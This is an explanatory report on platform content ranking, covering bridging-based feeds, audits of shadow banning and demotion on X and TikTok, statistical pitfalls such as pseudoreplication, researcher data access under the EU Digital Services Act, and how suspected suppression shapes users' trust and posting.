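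Suppose a platform ranks posts by multiplying their approval rates on the left and the right. A cake recipe liked by 80% of the left and 75% of the right scores 0.60. The best article on immigration, a careful piece that many people on both sides respect, gets 50% and 45%, so it scores 0.225. If the platform has enough recipes, which don't divide people politically, that article never comes near the top of the feed.

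Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging topic-aware. A platform could compare articles about immigration only with each other and reserve a set number of places for them. If immigration articles got 4 of the 20 places in a feed, the careful article would probably get one, ahead of pieces that only one side found acceptable.

That would keep the topic visible, but someone would have to decide how many places it gets. A platform could copy each topic's share from its old feed, which would preserve whatever the engagement ranker had favoured. It could instead ask users what they want, but some would choose never to see politics. The platform would also have to draw the boundaries between topics. An article about a mistaken deportation would compete with different posts under "immigration" than under "government errors", and a classifier would have to make that choice for millions of posts.

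Bridging within topics also doesn't help an accurate article that only one side welcomes. The report on the mistaken deportation might rank below a bland guide to visa rules because supporters of the government disliked it. If the platform compared only articles about the deportation, the report could still rank below one that played down the officials' mistake.

### Minorities and justified dissent

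Some causes deserve an audience even though their opponents will never approve. In the United States of the 1850s, a bridging feed that ranked posts by approval from both slaveholders and their opponents would have put demands for immediate abolition far below proposals for compromise. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, raises the same concern about factual claims, since bridging may neglect divisive ones even when people can verify them as true or false.

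Ovadya and Thorburn discuss several such objections themselves. Critics argue that people shouldn't try to bridge every divide, for instance with a group that rejects human rights, and that even destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims to improve conflict, not to end it or move everyone to the centre. They also say that people can approve of something without agreeing with it. A conservative might value a well-argued liberal essay without accepting its conclusion.

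This reply works when each side can respect the other's arguments. It does little for abolitionists, whose opponents objected to their speaking at all. It also depends on what the platform measures. A like can mean either "I agree" or "this was worth reading", so a platform that relies on likes will often reward agreement.

Another objection is that both sides may share a prejudice. Suppose a platform uses left and right as its two groups, and a small minority of its users are Travellers, an ethnic group with a tradition of moving from place to place. One post calls Travellers thieves, and a Traveller replies. The approval rates in this example are invented.

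| Post | Left | Right | Travellers | Product of left and right | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accusation | 60% | 60% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| The reply | 25% | 20% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.048 |

With two groups, the platform promotes the accusation and demotes the reply. Counting Travellers as a third group reverses the order, but the reply still scores far below the 0.51 of a recipe that 80% of every group likes. If the platform recognises every group that asks, people who believe that vaccines are a plot could lower the ranking of medical advice in the same way that Travellers lower the ranking of the accusation.

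Ovadya and Thorburn accept that shared prejudice is a problem and say that bridging may need extra constraints. For example, a platform could keep its rules against hate speech and apply bridging only to posts that follow them. That would deal with the accusation, but the reply still wouldn't reach an audience.

Other writers have looked for ways to guarantee small groups a share of attention. *Community by Design* calls Polis's product formula largely ad hoc and describes an alternative in which a group's weight grows with its size, but less than proportionally. Under a square-root rule, a group of 10,000 people gets ten times the weight of a group of 100, instead of a hundred times. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that bridging methods typically offer no theoretical guarantees, including that minority voices will be represented. A platform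 could guarantee representation by reserving places. If Travellers made up 5% of users, the posts they valued most could fill at least one place in twenty, however other users rated those posts.

There is some evidence that bridging doesn't reward vagueness, though critics might expect it to, since everyone can read what they like into "we need a fair system". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis consultations with how well they bridged two groups, measured by the lower of the groups' approval rates. It found no significant link in any of the consultations, and suggests that people may unite around concrete proposals. But politicians posting on a social network may have more reason to be vague than participants in a consultation, who have come to find solutions.

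Ovadya and Thorburn's strongest argument is their comparison of bridging with current feeds. Ranking by engagement also rewards some kinds of speech over others, and platforms introduced it with much less scrutiny than bridging now receives. If a feed already favours whoever provokes the most outrage, a minority may well do better under bridging. Advocates still have to show this for each group and compare bridging with a chronological feed, where a post's position doesn't depend on approval from anyone's opponents.

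The case for bridging is stronger for notes than for whole feeds. A note appears directly under someone else's post and tends to reduce how often people share that post, so requiring broad agreement first is reasonable. When a note fails to get that agreement, its author can still publish the same correction as an ordinary post. In a feed ranked by bridging, that post would have to pass the same test, and the people it corrects could push it down.

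## Detecting demotion from outside

X publishes the votes behind each Community Note, so anyone can recount them. With an ordinary feed, outsiders see only the results, such as view counts and search pages, and have to infer what the platform did. If a post gets 300 views, the platform may have demoted it, or readers may have found it dull. An *audit*, a systematic test of a system's behaviour by people who do not run it, has to separate these explanations. The table gives the main methods, from weakest to strongest.

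| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one's own view counts | Reach has fallen | Why it fell |
| Checking from a second account | The platform hides an account from search, or a reply from a thread | Downtiering in feeds |
| Sock-puppet accounts (automated users run by researchers) | How a feed responds to a particular behaviour | What real people see, or how many viewers a post lost |
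| Panels of public counters | Whether groups of accounts differ in reach | Whether the ranking or the audience caused the difference |
| Randomised switching of feeds | What a whole ranking system does to its users | Which rule or prediction lowered a particular post |
| Platform logs | Which labels and cuts the platform applied to a post | Exactly how many views the post would otherwise have had |

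The order is only approximate. An author can prove a search ban beyond doubt by checking from a second account, but can't learn anything about a particular post from even a very large feed experiment.

### View counts and second accounts

People who suspect a demotion usually look first at their own view counts, but reach varies too much for one post's low view count to be evidence of it. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, studied millions of posts on X and found that views per follower ranged over nine orders of magnitude.

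People tend to check their numbers after an unusually bad week, and a more typical week is likely to follow whatever they do. An author who deletes a post about abortion law on Monday and sees her views recover by Friday may wrongly conclude that the platform had penalized her for it.

Authors can get better evidence by randomizing which posts include the feature they suspect is demoted. Someone who thinks that X demotes links could write 60 posts, toss a coin for each, and include a link only if it lands heads. Holidays, big news days and the author's better ideas would then affect both kinds of post about equally. If the posts with links got clearly fewer views, that would show that links reduced this author's views, but not whether X had a rule against links or people reacted less to posts with them.

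A second account can help detect restrictions that leave a visible trace, such as the search suggestion ban on Danny Mekić or a reply hidden from a thread, but not downtiering.

### Testing Twitter accounts in bulk

Researchers can automate these checks and run them on many accounts. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for search suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans. A positive result was reliable at the time of the test, and a person could confirm it by looking, so the results could not overestimate shadow banning. But they could underestimate it, because Twitter may have had other ways to reduce reach that nobody knew how to test for.

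The team started from four groups of accounts and worked outwards through the people they had replied to or retweeted.

| Starting group | Average share of accounts with a ban |
|---|---|
| Random accounts created before late 2015 | 2.34% |
| Suspected bots | 1.97% |
| Celebrities | 0.74% |
| Members of the French parliament | 0.50% |

The mildest restriction was also the most common. Search suggestions left out 41,071 accounts, while only 3,681 had a ghost ban.

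Twitter had blamed such restrictions on bugs. If a bug struck accounts at random, the bans would be spread evenly, but Le Merrer and colleagues found them in clusters. In the networks around randomly sampled accounts, 17% of a banned account's contacts were also banned, compared with 2% of the contacts of other accounts. This makes a random bug very unlikely but doesn't rule out a faulty classifier, which could easily hit people who write in the same style and talk to each other. A spam filter working as intended would also produce clusters.

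A second team, Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, used shadowban.eu, a public website that ran similar checks. According to their poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, they sampled 30 users from each of 1,607 American counties and ran six rounds of tests between June 2020 and June 2021. They also checked for replies that Twitter showed only after a click on "show more replies". An early summary, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), reported that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had at least one of the four restrictions at some point.

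This figure is compatible with the 2.34% from the French study, which tested each account once, for three restrictions. If 2% of accounts had a ban in any given round, the share banned at least once over six rounds could range from 2%, if the same accounts were banned every time, to 12%, if different accounts were.

*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) covers about 25,000 accounts and concludes that shadow bans were relatively rare, more likely to affect accounts that behaved like bots, and less likely to affect verified users. However, the finding about bots depends on the type of restriction. In their 2021 summary, Jaidka and colleagues found that bot-like accounts were more likely to have search bans and ghost bans, but less likely to have their replies moved behind an extra click. Accounts that discussed politics were more likely to have their replies moved.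 Saying that Twitter mostly restricted bots would therefore be misleading about the form of demotion that most affected political discussion.

Such findings also go out of date. Jaidka and colleagues linked hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM to bans in 2020 but not in 2021. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports that Shadowban.eu has closed, so nobody can use it to repeat the audit on today's X.

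### Sock puppets on TikTok

Researchers can study a personalised feed by creating pairs of automated accounts, called sock puppets, that differ in only one respect. If both scroll through TikTok but only one lingers on cooking videos, a growing difference between their feeds probably comes from the lingering. To audit demotion, researchers could give many sock puppets the same interests and count how often each side of a political dispute appears in their feeds.

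In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of what shapes TikTok's recommendations, which took them about nine person-months. One team had published incomplete code, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. One earlier audit had set its accounts to look for videos about a sports event held that year, and TikTok was no longer likely to recommend those videos.

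TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement, and one in twenty was a livestream. The web page's structure changed several times during the new study. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up.

Earlier studies had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. This difference does not by itself show that TikTok changed its algorithm, because the recommender may not have received most of the team's likes and follows. When the team requested its accounts' data under EU privacy law, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing.

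Anyone planning such an audit should check early that the platform registers what the sock puppets do, and should publish working code along with the videos the sock puppets saw. Running many pairs of accounts also helps. The new study used one pair in most settings, and a thousand videos shown to one pair reveal a lot about those two accounts but little about how much other pairs would vary.

In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for sock puppets by studying a feed that looks the same to everyone. They recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular page every two minutes for 11 months. Posts with more comments and recent votes stayed near the top for longer. But when the team controlled for the other factors they measured, posts with a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) dropped out sooner. They think this may reflect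 some influence they couldn't observe. Outsiders may therefore be unable to explain a feed's ranking even when they can see every position in it.

### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay used TikTok's public counters to compare the reach of opposing political sides. They first chose 67 accounts to represent both sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Between 3 and 28 April 2026, they took 556,946 hourly readings of the views, likes, comments, shares and saves on 2,753 videos from these accounts. They used votes from three language models to identify which videos were about these subjects. To compare large and small accounts, they measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

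The first analysis pooled the readings, treating each hour of each video as separate evidence. The gap between the two sides on Israel and Palestine then had a p-value below 10<sup>−140</sup>, and the gap on Trump had an even smaller one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The usual calculation assumes that the observations are independent, but these were not, because a video with 50,000 views at noon will have about the same number, or somewhat more, at one o'clock.

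Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Measuring one Dane and one Spaniard a thousand times each gives very precise heights for those two people, but almost no evidence about whether Danes are taller than Spaniards. Auditors therefore have to choose the right *unit of analysis*, which is what they count as one independent observation.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of repeated readings is worth:

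n<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *N* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number per account, and *r* is the correlation between readings from the same account. An *r* of 0 means that readings from one account are no more alike than readings from different accounts, and an *r* of 1 means that all readings from an account are the same. The TikTok data contain about 8,313 readings per account, so an illustrative correlation of 0.5 gives 556,946 / (1 + 8,312 × 0.5), or about 134.

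| Correlation within an account | What 556,946 readings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 556,946 independent observations |
| 0.01 | 6,621 |
| 0.1 | 669 |
| 0.5 | 134 |
| 1 | 67 |

Ibrahim and Girmay would have needed more accounts, because collecting data more often would barely have helped. Checking the counters every minute would have given them more than 33 million readings, but at a correlation of 0.5 these would still have been equivalent to 134 independent observations.

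The measured correlation between readings of the same video was 0.98, so the 173,050 readings on the three subjects contained about as much information as 960 separate videos. The videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and an account's videos share its followers, style and language.

Ibrahim and Girmay also tested the pooled method on data in which no political effect could exist, which they created by randomly shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times. The pooled test still found a statistically significant gap 95% of the time. A test that used accounts as the unit did so 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

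The comparison used the highest view count recorded for each video and then the median for each account. This left 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump accounts, and 13 pro-Israel and 12 pro-Palestinian ones. If someone picked one account at random from each side, the pro-Trump account would have the greater reach per follower about 54% of the time, and the pro-Israel account about 53%. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. Too few accounts had relevant videos on immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion.

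Pooling videos can distort the size of a gap as well as its p-value. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared individual videos about Trump, the pro-Trump video did better in about 70% of pairings. Accounts contributed from one to 164 videos on a subject, so a few prolific accounts could dominate that comparison unless each account is counted only once.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to politics. The pro-Palestinian accounts were larger and posted mostly in Arabic, and their median video was less than an hour old at the first reading, compared with 128 hours for pro-Israel videos. Dividing views by followers doesn't fully correct for account size. Among the accounts posting about Trump, ten times as many followers came with only about 5.4 times as many views, so the larger account would have 46% fewer views per follower even without any demotion.

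### What the TikTok audit leaves open

The audit rules out only large gaps. The 95% confidence interval for how often a pro-Israel account would do better than a pro-Palestinian one runs from about 30% to 76%. Even if the true figure were 75%, the test would have missed it about a third of the time. A smaller disadvantage could matter a great deal to a campaign group and still go undetected in a sample of 25 accounts.

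The method could also miss the demotion of single posts. Suppose that, without demotion, an account's nine videos on the war would get 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 500 views per 1,000 followers. If the platform cut the last one to 5 because it showed something the platform would prefer people not to see, the account's median would fall only from 80 to 75. Ibrahim and Girmay also compared individual videos, using a model that allowed for several coming from the same account, and again found no significant gap between the sides. But that model compares averages for the two sides and wasn't designed to detect a few suppressed videos.

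A comparison between sides would also miss a demotion that affected both equally. If TikTok halved the reach of all videos about the war, both sides would lose half their viewers and the ratio between their audiences would stay the same. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the reach of these accounts with that of similar accounts that post about other subjects, or with the same accounts' reach before the change.

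Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents. Ibrahim and Girmay think this suggests a more engaged audience rather than suppression, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule suppression out. A platform could raise engagement per view by hiding a video from strangers. Suppose 1,000 followers and 9,000 strangers see a video, and 10% of the followers and 2% of the strangers like it. That makes 280 likes from 10,000 views, or 2.8%. If the platform shows it to the same followers but only 1,000 strangers, the rate rises to 6%. But a cut this severe across one whole side should have produced a large gap in reach, which the audit did not find.

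Ibrahim and Girmay recommend five steps for future audits:

1. Analyse the data at the level of the independent unit, and report how many independent observations the readings are worth before running any pooled test.
2. State what that unit is. If the suspected demotion applies to individual posts, use a model that allows for several posts from one account.
3. Account for differences in account size, the age of videos, language and region before blaming politics.
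4. Register the planned comparisons in advance, and publish the results of all the reasonable ways to run the analysis.
5. Report how large an effect the audit could have missed, and claim to have found a cause only after a randomised experiment on the platform.

The fourth step was to run 24 defensible versions of the analysis, varying the unit, the measure and the languages included, to guard against picking the most striking result. Nineteen gave significant results, but not all in the same direction.

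### Views per follower on X

Galeazzi and colleagues measured reach on X in a similar way, dividing a post's views by its author's number of followers. They used two collections of posts that other researchers had compiled. One contained more than 17 million posts about military aid to Ukraine, of which only 4.3 million had usable view counts. The other contained about 35 million posts about the 2024 American presidential election. After removing replies, reposts and quotes, they compared 1.8 million posts from the first and 7.2 million from the second.

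| Type of post | Median views per follower, Ukraine | Median views per follower, US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Link to another unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |

In the Ukraine data, posts without links got about seven times as many views per follower as posts with news links, and in the election data nearly five times as many. The political leaning of the linked source made comparatively little difference. Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that X systematically penalised links.

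Their significance tests count every post separately, so the tiny p-values have the same weakness as the pooled TikTok result. This weakness matters less here because the gap is large and consistent across the two collections. The main problem is that accounts that often post links may differ from accounts that don't. One account in the election data averaged 38 posts a day, 97.5% of which contained links. Its followers may ignore most of its posts, with or without links. Comparing posts with and without links by the same author would remove such differences.

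Galeazzi and colleagues argue that readers' interests are unlikely to explain the gap because links to all kinds of sources did worse. But as X's code illustrates, a ranker that scores posts higher for predicted replies and reposts can push down links of every kind without any rule against them. The data fit either a rule-based or a learned demotion. If some of the gap comes from differences between accounts, a factor of seven overstates the effect of either.

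Galeazzi and colleagues also compared pairs of well-known accounts. The Russian state broadcaster RT had a median of 0.007 views per follower, a twelfth of the median for the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site. They think this strongly supports the idea that X reduced RT's visibility, because similar shares of both outlets' viewers reposted what they saw. Donald Trump's median was about four times Kamala Harris's.

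These comparisons use 811 posts from the two news outlets and 690 from the two politicians, but each compares only two accounts. More posts would make each account's median more precise but wouldn't explain why the medians differ. For example, RT might have had more followers who had stopped using X. The evidence is somewhat stronger because RT and the Russian foreign ministry also did worse than other accounts with similar numbers of followers. This justifies asking X whether it had restricted them, but it doesn't show that it had.

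To look for political bias, the team used a better unit, the account. They calculated an average for each account and compared accounts with opposing views. Among ordinary users, the median was 0.118 for supporters of military aid to Ukraine and 0.136 for opponents. It was 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for his opponents. None of the differences between political sides was significant. Account-level comparisons on both TikTok and X therefore showed no clear political gap in reach.

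### Switching people's feeds at random

Randomly assigning people to different feeds can show how a ranking system affects them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Users could already choose between the two feeds, so the researchers ran the experiment without X's involvement, paying participants to stay on the feed they were assigned.

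People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policies and current events than those who kept the chronological feed. They also followed more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization.

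The study's finding about demotion comes instead from the participants who installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, whichever feed they had been using. On average, news organisations wrote about 27 of the 100 posts in the chronological feed and 11 in the algorithmic one. Allowing for differences between users, the algorithm reduced the share of news posts by 58%. Posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets fell by more than half, while posts by political activists became 27% more common.

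Gauthier and colleagues had 268,532 posts from each type of feed, and they avoided pseudoreplication by accounting for the many posts that came from the same participant. Comparing two feeds from the same person also removes differences in people's interests and the accounts they follow. This is much stronger evidence than comparing RT with the Kyiv Independent.

The experiment shows a demotion relative to the chronological feed, which favours news organisations because they post often. The algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which leaves less room for accounts they do follow. The experiment therefore can't show whether X had a rule against news outlets, whether its ranker had learned that their posts attract few replies, or how much of the fall came from the added posts. X has also replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the 58% fall may not apply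 today.

### What only the platform's records can settle

A platform can answer questions about a particular post that none of these methods can. Its records could show whether the post had a visibility label, which classifier flagged it, what its score was before and after any cut, and how often it was considered for someone's feed but left out. Outsiders see only the final number of views, which depends on both the ranker's decisions and readers' reactions.

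With records for many posts, researchers could also estimate how much a rule reduces posts' reach by comparing posts just above and just below a classifier's threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method to study deleted comments on Facebook. The comparison requires records of posts that narrowly escaped demotion as well as those that were demoted.

Learned demotion has no threshold, so researchers need an experiment or access to the ranker to detect it. Twitter once withheld its ranking algorithm from a randomly chosen group of users for comparison. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a 2022 study of this group by Huszár and colleagues, who found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries they examined, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. Even with the platform's own randomised data, the result depended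 on whether the researchers looked at groups or individual politicians.

Platforms can choose which records to hand over, which limits what outsiders can prove from them. Galeazzi and colleagues warn that a company could alter the data it supplies to hide its interventions, and suggest checking that data against independently collected copies of the same posts. This would work for view counts, but outsiders have no independent copy of internal scores or labels.

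### Access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers lost some of their best sources of data just as these questions became more important. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, now requires the largest services, those that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, to share data with researchers. Reddit and ChatGPT were added to this group in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

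Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data, according to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. For data that isn't public, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". Coimisiún na Meán handles most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

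The public route could supply view counts like those Ibrahim and Girmay collected through a third-party service, but not labels or ranking scores. Access also depends heavily on the company. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms disagree about which data count as public. Bruns also describes an independent tracker to which researchers reported that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Data access was also an issue in the EU's €120 million fine on X, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) examine in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

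Only the route to non-public data could settle questions about demotion. According to European Commission guidance (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study risks to society that the law calls "systemic", and publish their results free of charge. They must also protect personal data and show that they need the data they request. A team that wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

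The European Commission reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. One team learned in February, after about 80 working days, that its request for TikTok data had failed on five of seven criteria. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) lists the reasons, including too little proof that the applicants were researchers and too little justification for the data and time periods requested. In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data.

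Applicants have to justify their choice of data without knowing exactly what a platform keeps. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far. X's published code helps because it includes the names of some labels and shows where the system applies them. To study demotion, researchers could ask for a random sample of all posts from a fixed period, with each post's labels, classifier scores, ranking scores before and after any cut, and view count. They would also need the thresholds and weights in force at the time.

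Even a successful application would do little for someone like Nadja Glatt. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to study risks to society, but it does not entitle an author to learn why a particular post stopped reaching people.

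## What suspected demotion does to trust and speech

Authors who can't learn why a post stopped reaching people have to guess, and some conclude that the platform demoted it. They may be wrong, but the belief can still change what they post and whether they trust the platform.

### Who believes it

Gabriel Nicholas ran the best-known survey, the *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. Risius and Blasiak report that 9.2% of the 1,006 US social media users surveyed said a platform had shadow banned them. Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that these people were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or positions on social issues (29%).

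In the survey figures that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, 44% reached this conclusion because their engagement dropped, and 42% had checked from a second account. Of these two methods, only checking from a second account can confirm a restriction, and only if the restriction leaves a visible trace. The percentages probably describe 274 people, the number that Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* gives out of a sample of 1,205. The margin of error would then be about six percentage points, so the two methods may have been equally common.

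A newer survey found a somewhat higher share among people who post on TikTok. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 British users in 2023 and 2024. After weighting, 14.1% said TikTok had suppressed their content and 12.8% said it had removed some. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so they don't show that the belief is spreading. The British questionnaire also gave a video with very few views as a possible sign of suppression, which may have prompted some people to report suppression.

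Reports of suppression differed by ethnicity more than reports of removal did. Among Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity respondents combined, 22.5% reported suppression and 15.3% reported removal, compared with 12.5% and 12.3% of white respondents. When Ungless and colleagues controlled for gender, sexuality and disability, ethnicity still helped predict reports of suppression but not of removal.

TikTok may have demoted these groups' videos more often without removing more of them. Or, since authors usually have to infer suppression, those who have heard about bias against their group may be quicker to attribute a low view count to suppression. The survey can't separate these explanations.

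Disabled respondents reported more suppression and removal than other respondents, even after Ungless and colleagues allowed for how often they had posted on controversial topics. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators had deliberately suppressed content featuring disabled people. That history makes these respondents' suspicion reasonable, though it doesn't prove that TikTok demoted any of their videos.

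### Testing suspicions together

Daniel Delmonaco, Samuel Mayworm and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people of different races, genders and sexual orientations about their experiences on several platforms. The University of Michigan's article *Shadowbanning* describes how some users test each other's suspicions and share the results, which the team calls "collaborative algorithm investigation". Many of those who believed a platform had shadow banned them felt frustrated and thought worse of it.

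A group can discover things that one author can't, such as whether ten strangers all fail to find an account in search. But it can also produce convincing evidence of a shadow ban that never happened. If each of a group's 200 members has a one in ten chance of an unusually bad week, about 20 will have one in a typical week. If those 20 post their falling view counts and the other 180 say nothing, the group will see 20 apparent victims.

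The group could avoid this by asking every member to report, including those who noticed nothing. It should also use testers who don't follow the account, since followers may still see posts hidden from strangers.

Mayworm advises platforms to explain why they suppress certain kinds of content and to validate users' experiences instead of denying them. The advice to explain is sound, but validation needs a limit, because a platform that hasn't demoted someone shouldn't imply that it has. It can take the complaint seriously by checking its records and telling the person what it found.

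### Denials and folklore

Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their online discussions for *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, whose title echoes a statement by Instagram's chief executive. Cotter argues that platforms practise "black box gaslighting" by using their authority as experts on the algorithm to make users doubt what they have learned about it themselves.

Suppose a dancer notices that strangers no longer see her posts under a hashtag. Instagram tells her that shadow banning doesn't exist and that her posts may not be engaging enough. She can't inspect the algorithm, so she begins to wonder whether she imagined the pattern. Instagram's explanation also makes it easier for journalists and followers to dismiss her criticism, even if she is right.

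Instagram's record supports part of this argument. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the company apologised to pole dancers and admitted to suppressing some hashtags and content before its chief executive made the denial. Meta also holds a patent on a way to hide a blocked comment from everyone except its author, according to Nicholas's essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. A spokesperson told Nicholas that Meta's patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses. The patent therefore doesn't show that Meta hid anyone's comments this way, but people who know about it may find a flat denial harder to believe.

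The word "gaslighting" suggests an intent to deceive, which interviews with users can't establish. A user who wrongly suspects demotion would feel dismissed even by a truthful denial. A later study, *Platform gaslighting*, found similar complaints among Jewish creators who campaign against antisemitism, Palestinian human rights advocates and sex-positive creators. People with very different politics can all feel belittled by a platform, so the feeling alone can't show which group, if any, the platform treats worse.

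In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) treats shadow banning as "algorithmic folklore", meaning beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Folklore in this sense can be true, so she does not have to decide whether users are right. In Reddit discussions about Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, she found that users disagreed about what a shadow ban was, how common it was and whether it existed. Some thought posts without an audience were simply poor.

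These users all lived under rules they couldn't read. Savolainen (2023), in *Who is the algorithm?*, compares the result to a wall instead of a sign, because it stops people without telling them what the rule is, so they can't obey it or argue against it. She also sees a dilemma that may have no solution, because publishing the rules would help some people exploit them, while hiding them makes everyone else less trusting.

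Interviews and forum posts are good evidence of how people reason about demotion and how their suspicions harm them. They can't show how often platforms demote posts, or whether a particular author lost reach for that reason. People who feel wronged are also more likely to join a discussion about shadow bans. Still, users sometimes notice a real restriction before the company admits it, as the pole dancers' case shows, so auditors can use their reports to decide where to look.

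### How belief changes what people post

People who fear demotion change their language. Risius and Blasiak describe users who write "S-E-G-G-S" instead of "sex" and others who avoid ethnic labels such as "AsianWomen". Savolainen found users policing themselves by rules they only believed to exist. In *How Activists in Finland Navigate Algorithmic Censorship on Social Media Platforms*, Bruns (2026) summarises a talk by Sanna Malinen, who notes that activists also increasingly have to take visibility algorithms into account.

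These precautions can backfire. Someone searching for "sex education" may not find a video labelled "seggs education". The video then gets fewer views, which seems to confirm that the platform suppresses the topic.

Suspecting a penalty can be enough to make an author avoid a subject. Suppose a nurse posts once a day and each post gets 10,000 views. She wants to write about contraception but thinks there is a 20% chance that the platform would then halve her reach for the next 30 days. She would lose 150,000 views if it did, so her expected loss is 30,000, three times the views the post would get. Even at a 7% chance, the expected loss would be slightly larger than the post's audience. If she cares mainly about reach, she will write about something else, even if the platform has no such rule.

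Now suppose the platform states, and she believes, that any penalty applies only to the post that triggered it. The most she can lose is 5,000 views, and at a 20% risk the expected loss is 1,000, which is low enough that publishing is still worthwhile. A platform can therefore reduce self-censorship by saying how large its penalties are and how long they last, even if it keeps its detection methods secret.

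Kojah and colleagues used diaries and interviews to study the burden of such precautions on eight creators, who were women, pole dancers, plus-size or LGBTQIA+. The creators did unpaid work to avoid suspected shadow bans, including emotional work and helping one another across platforms, but this didn't remove the uncertainty or secure their incomes. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the study identifies a burden that view counts don't measure. Creators who avoid a suspected penalty have still spent time doing so and may have dropped what they wanted to say.

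Beliefs about censorship don't always come from personal experience. In the British survey, nonbinary respondents were no more likely than men to report that their posts about social justice had been removed or suppressed, but they believed more strongly that TikTok's algorithm censors such posts. They may have picked up this belief, right or wrong, from other people. A few well-known cases could therefore silence many authors whom the platform has never demoted.

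Few people seem to leave a platform over suspected demotion. About 3% of the British respondents had stopped using TikTok, and only one person gave too much moderation or censorship as a reason. The survey recruited mainly current users, so it probably undercounts those who left. But leaving means giving up an audience, which is a bigger sacrifice than choosing different words.

### TikTok after its change of owners

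On 22 January 2026 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, handed control of the American business to a group of mostly American investors. One was the technology company Oracle, led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of Trump, videos about immigration raids, and videos about the fatal shootings of Alex Pretti and Renee Good in Minneapolis. One creator told followers that a video on Good's death appeared as a blank square, according to PBS's *TikTok users say they are being censored after change to U.S. ownership*. Other users couldn't send private messages containing the word "Epstein", the name of the late sex offender whose ties to Trump had troubled the administration.

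California Governor Gavin Newsom announced a review of whether TikTok had broken state law. His office said it had independently confirmed cases of TikTok suppressing criticism of Trump, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*.

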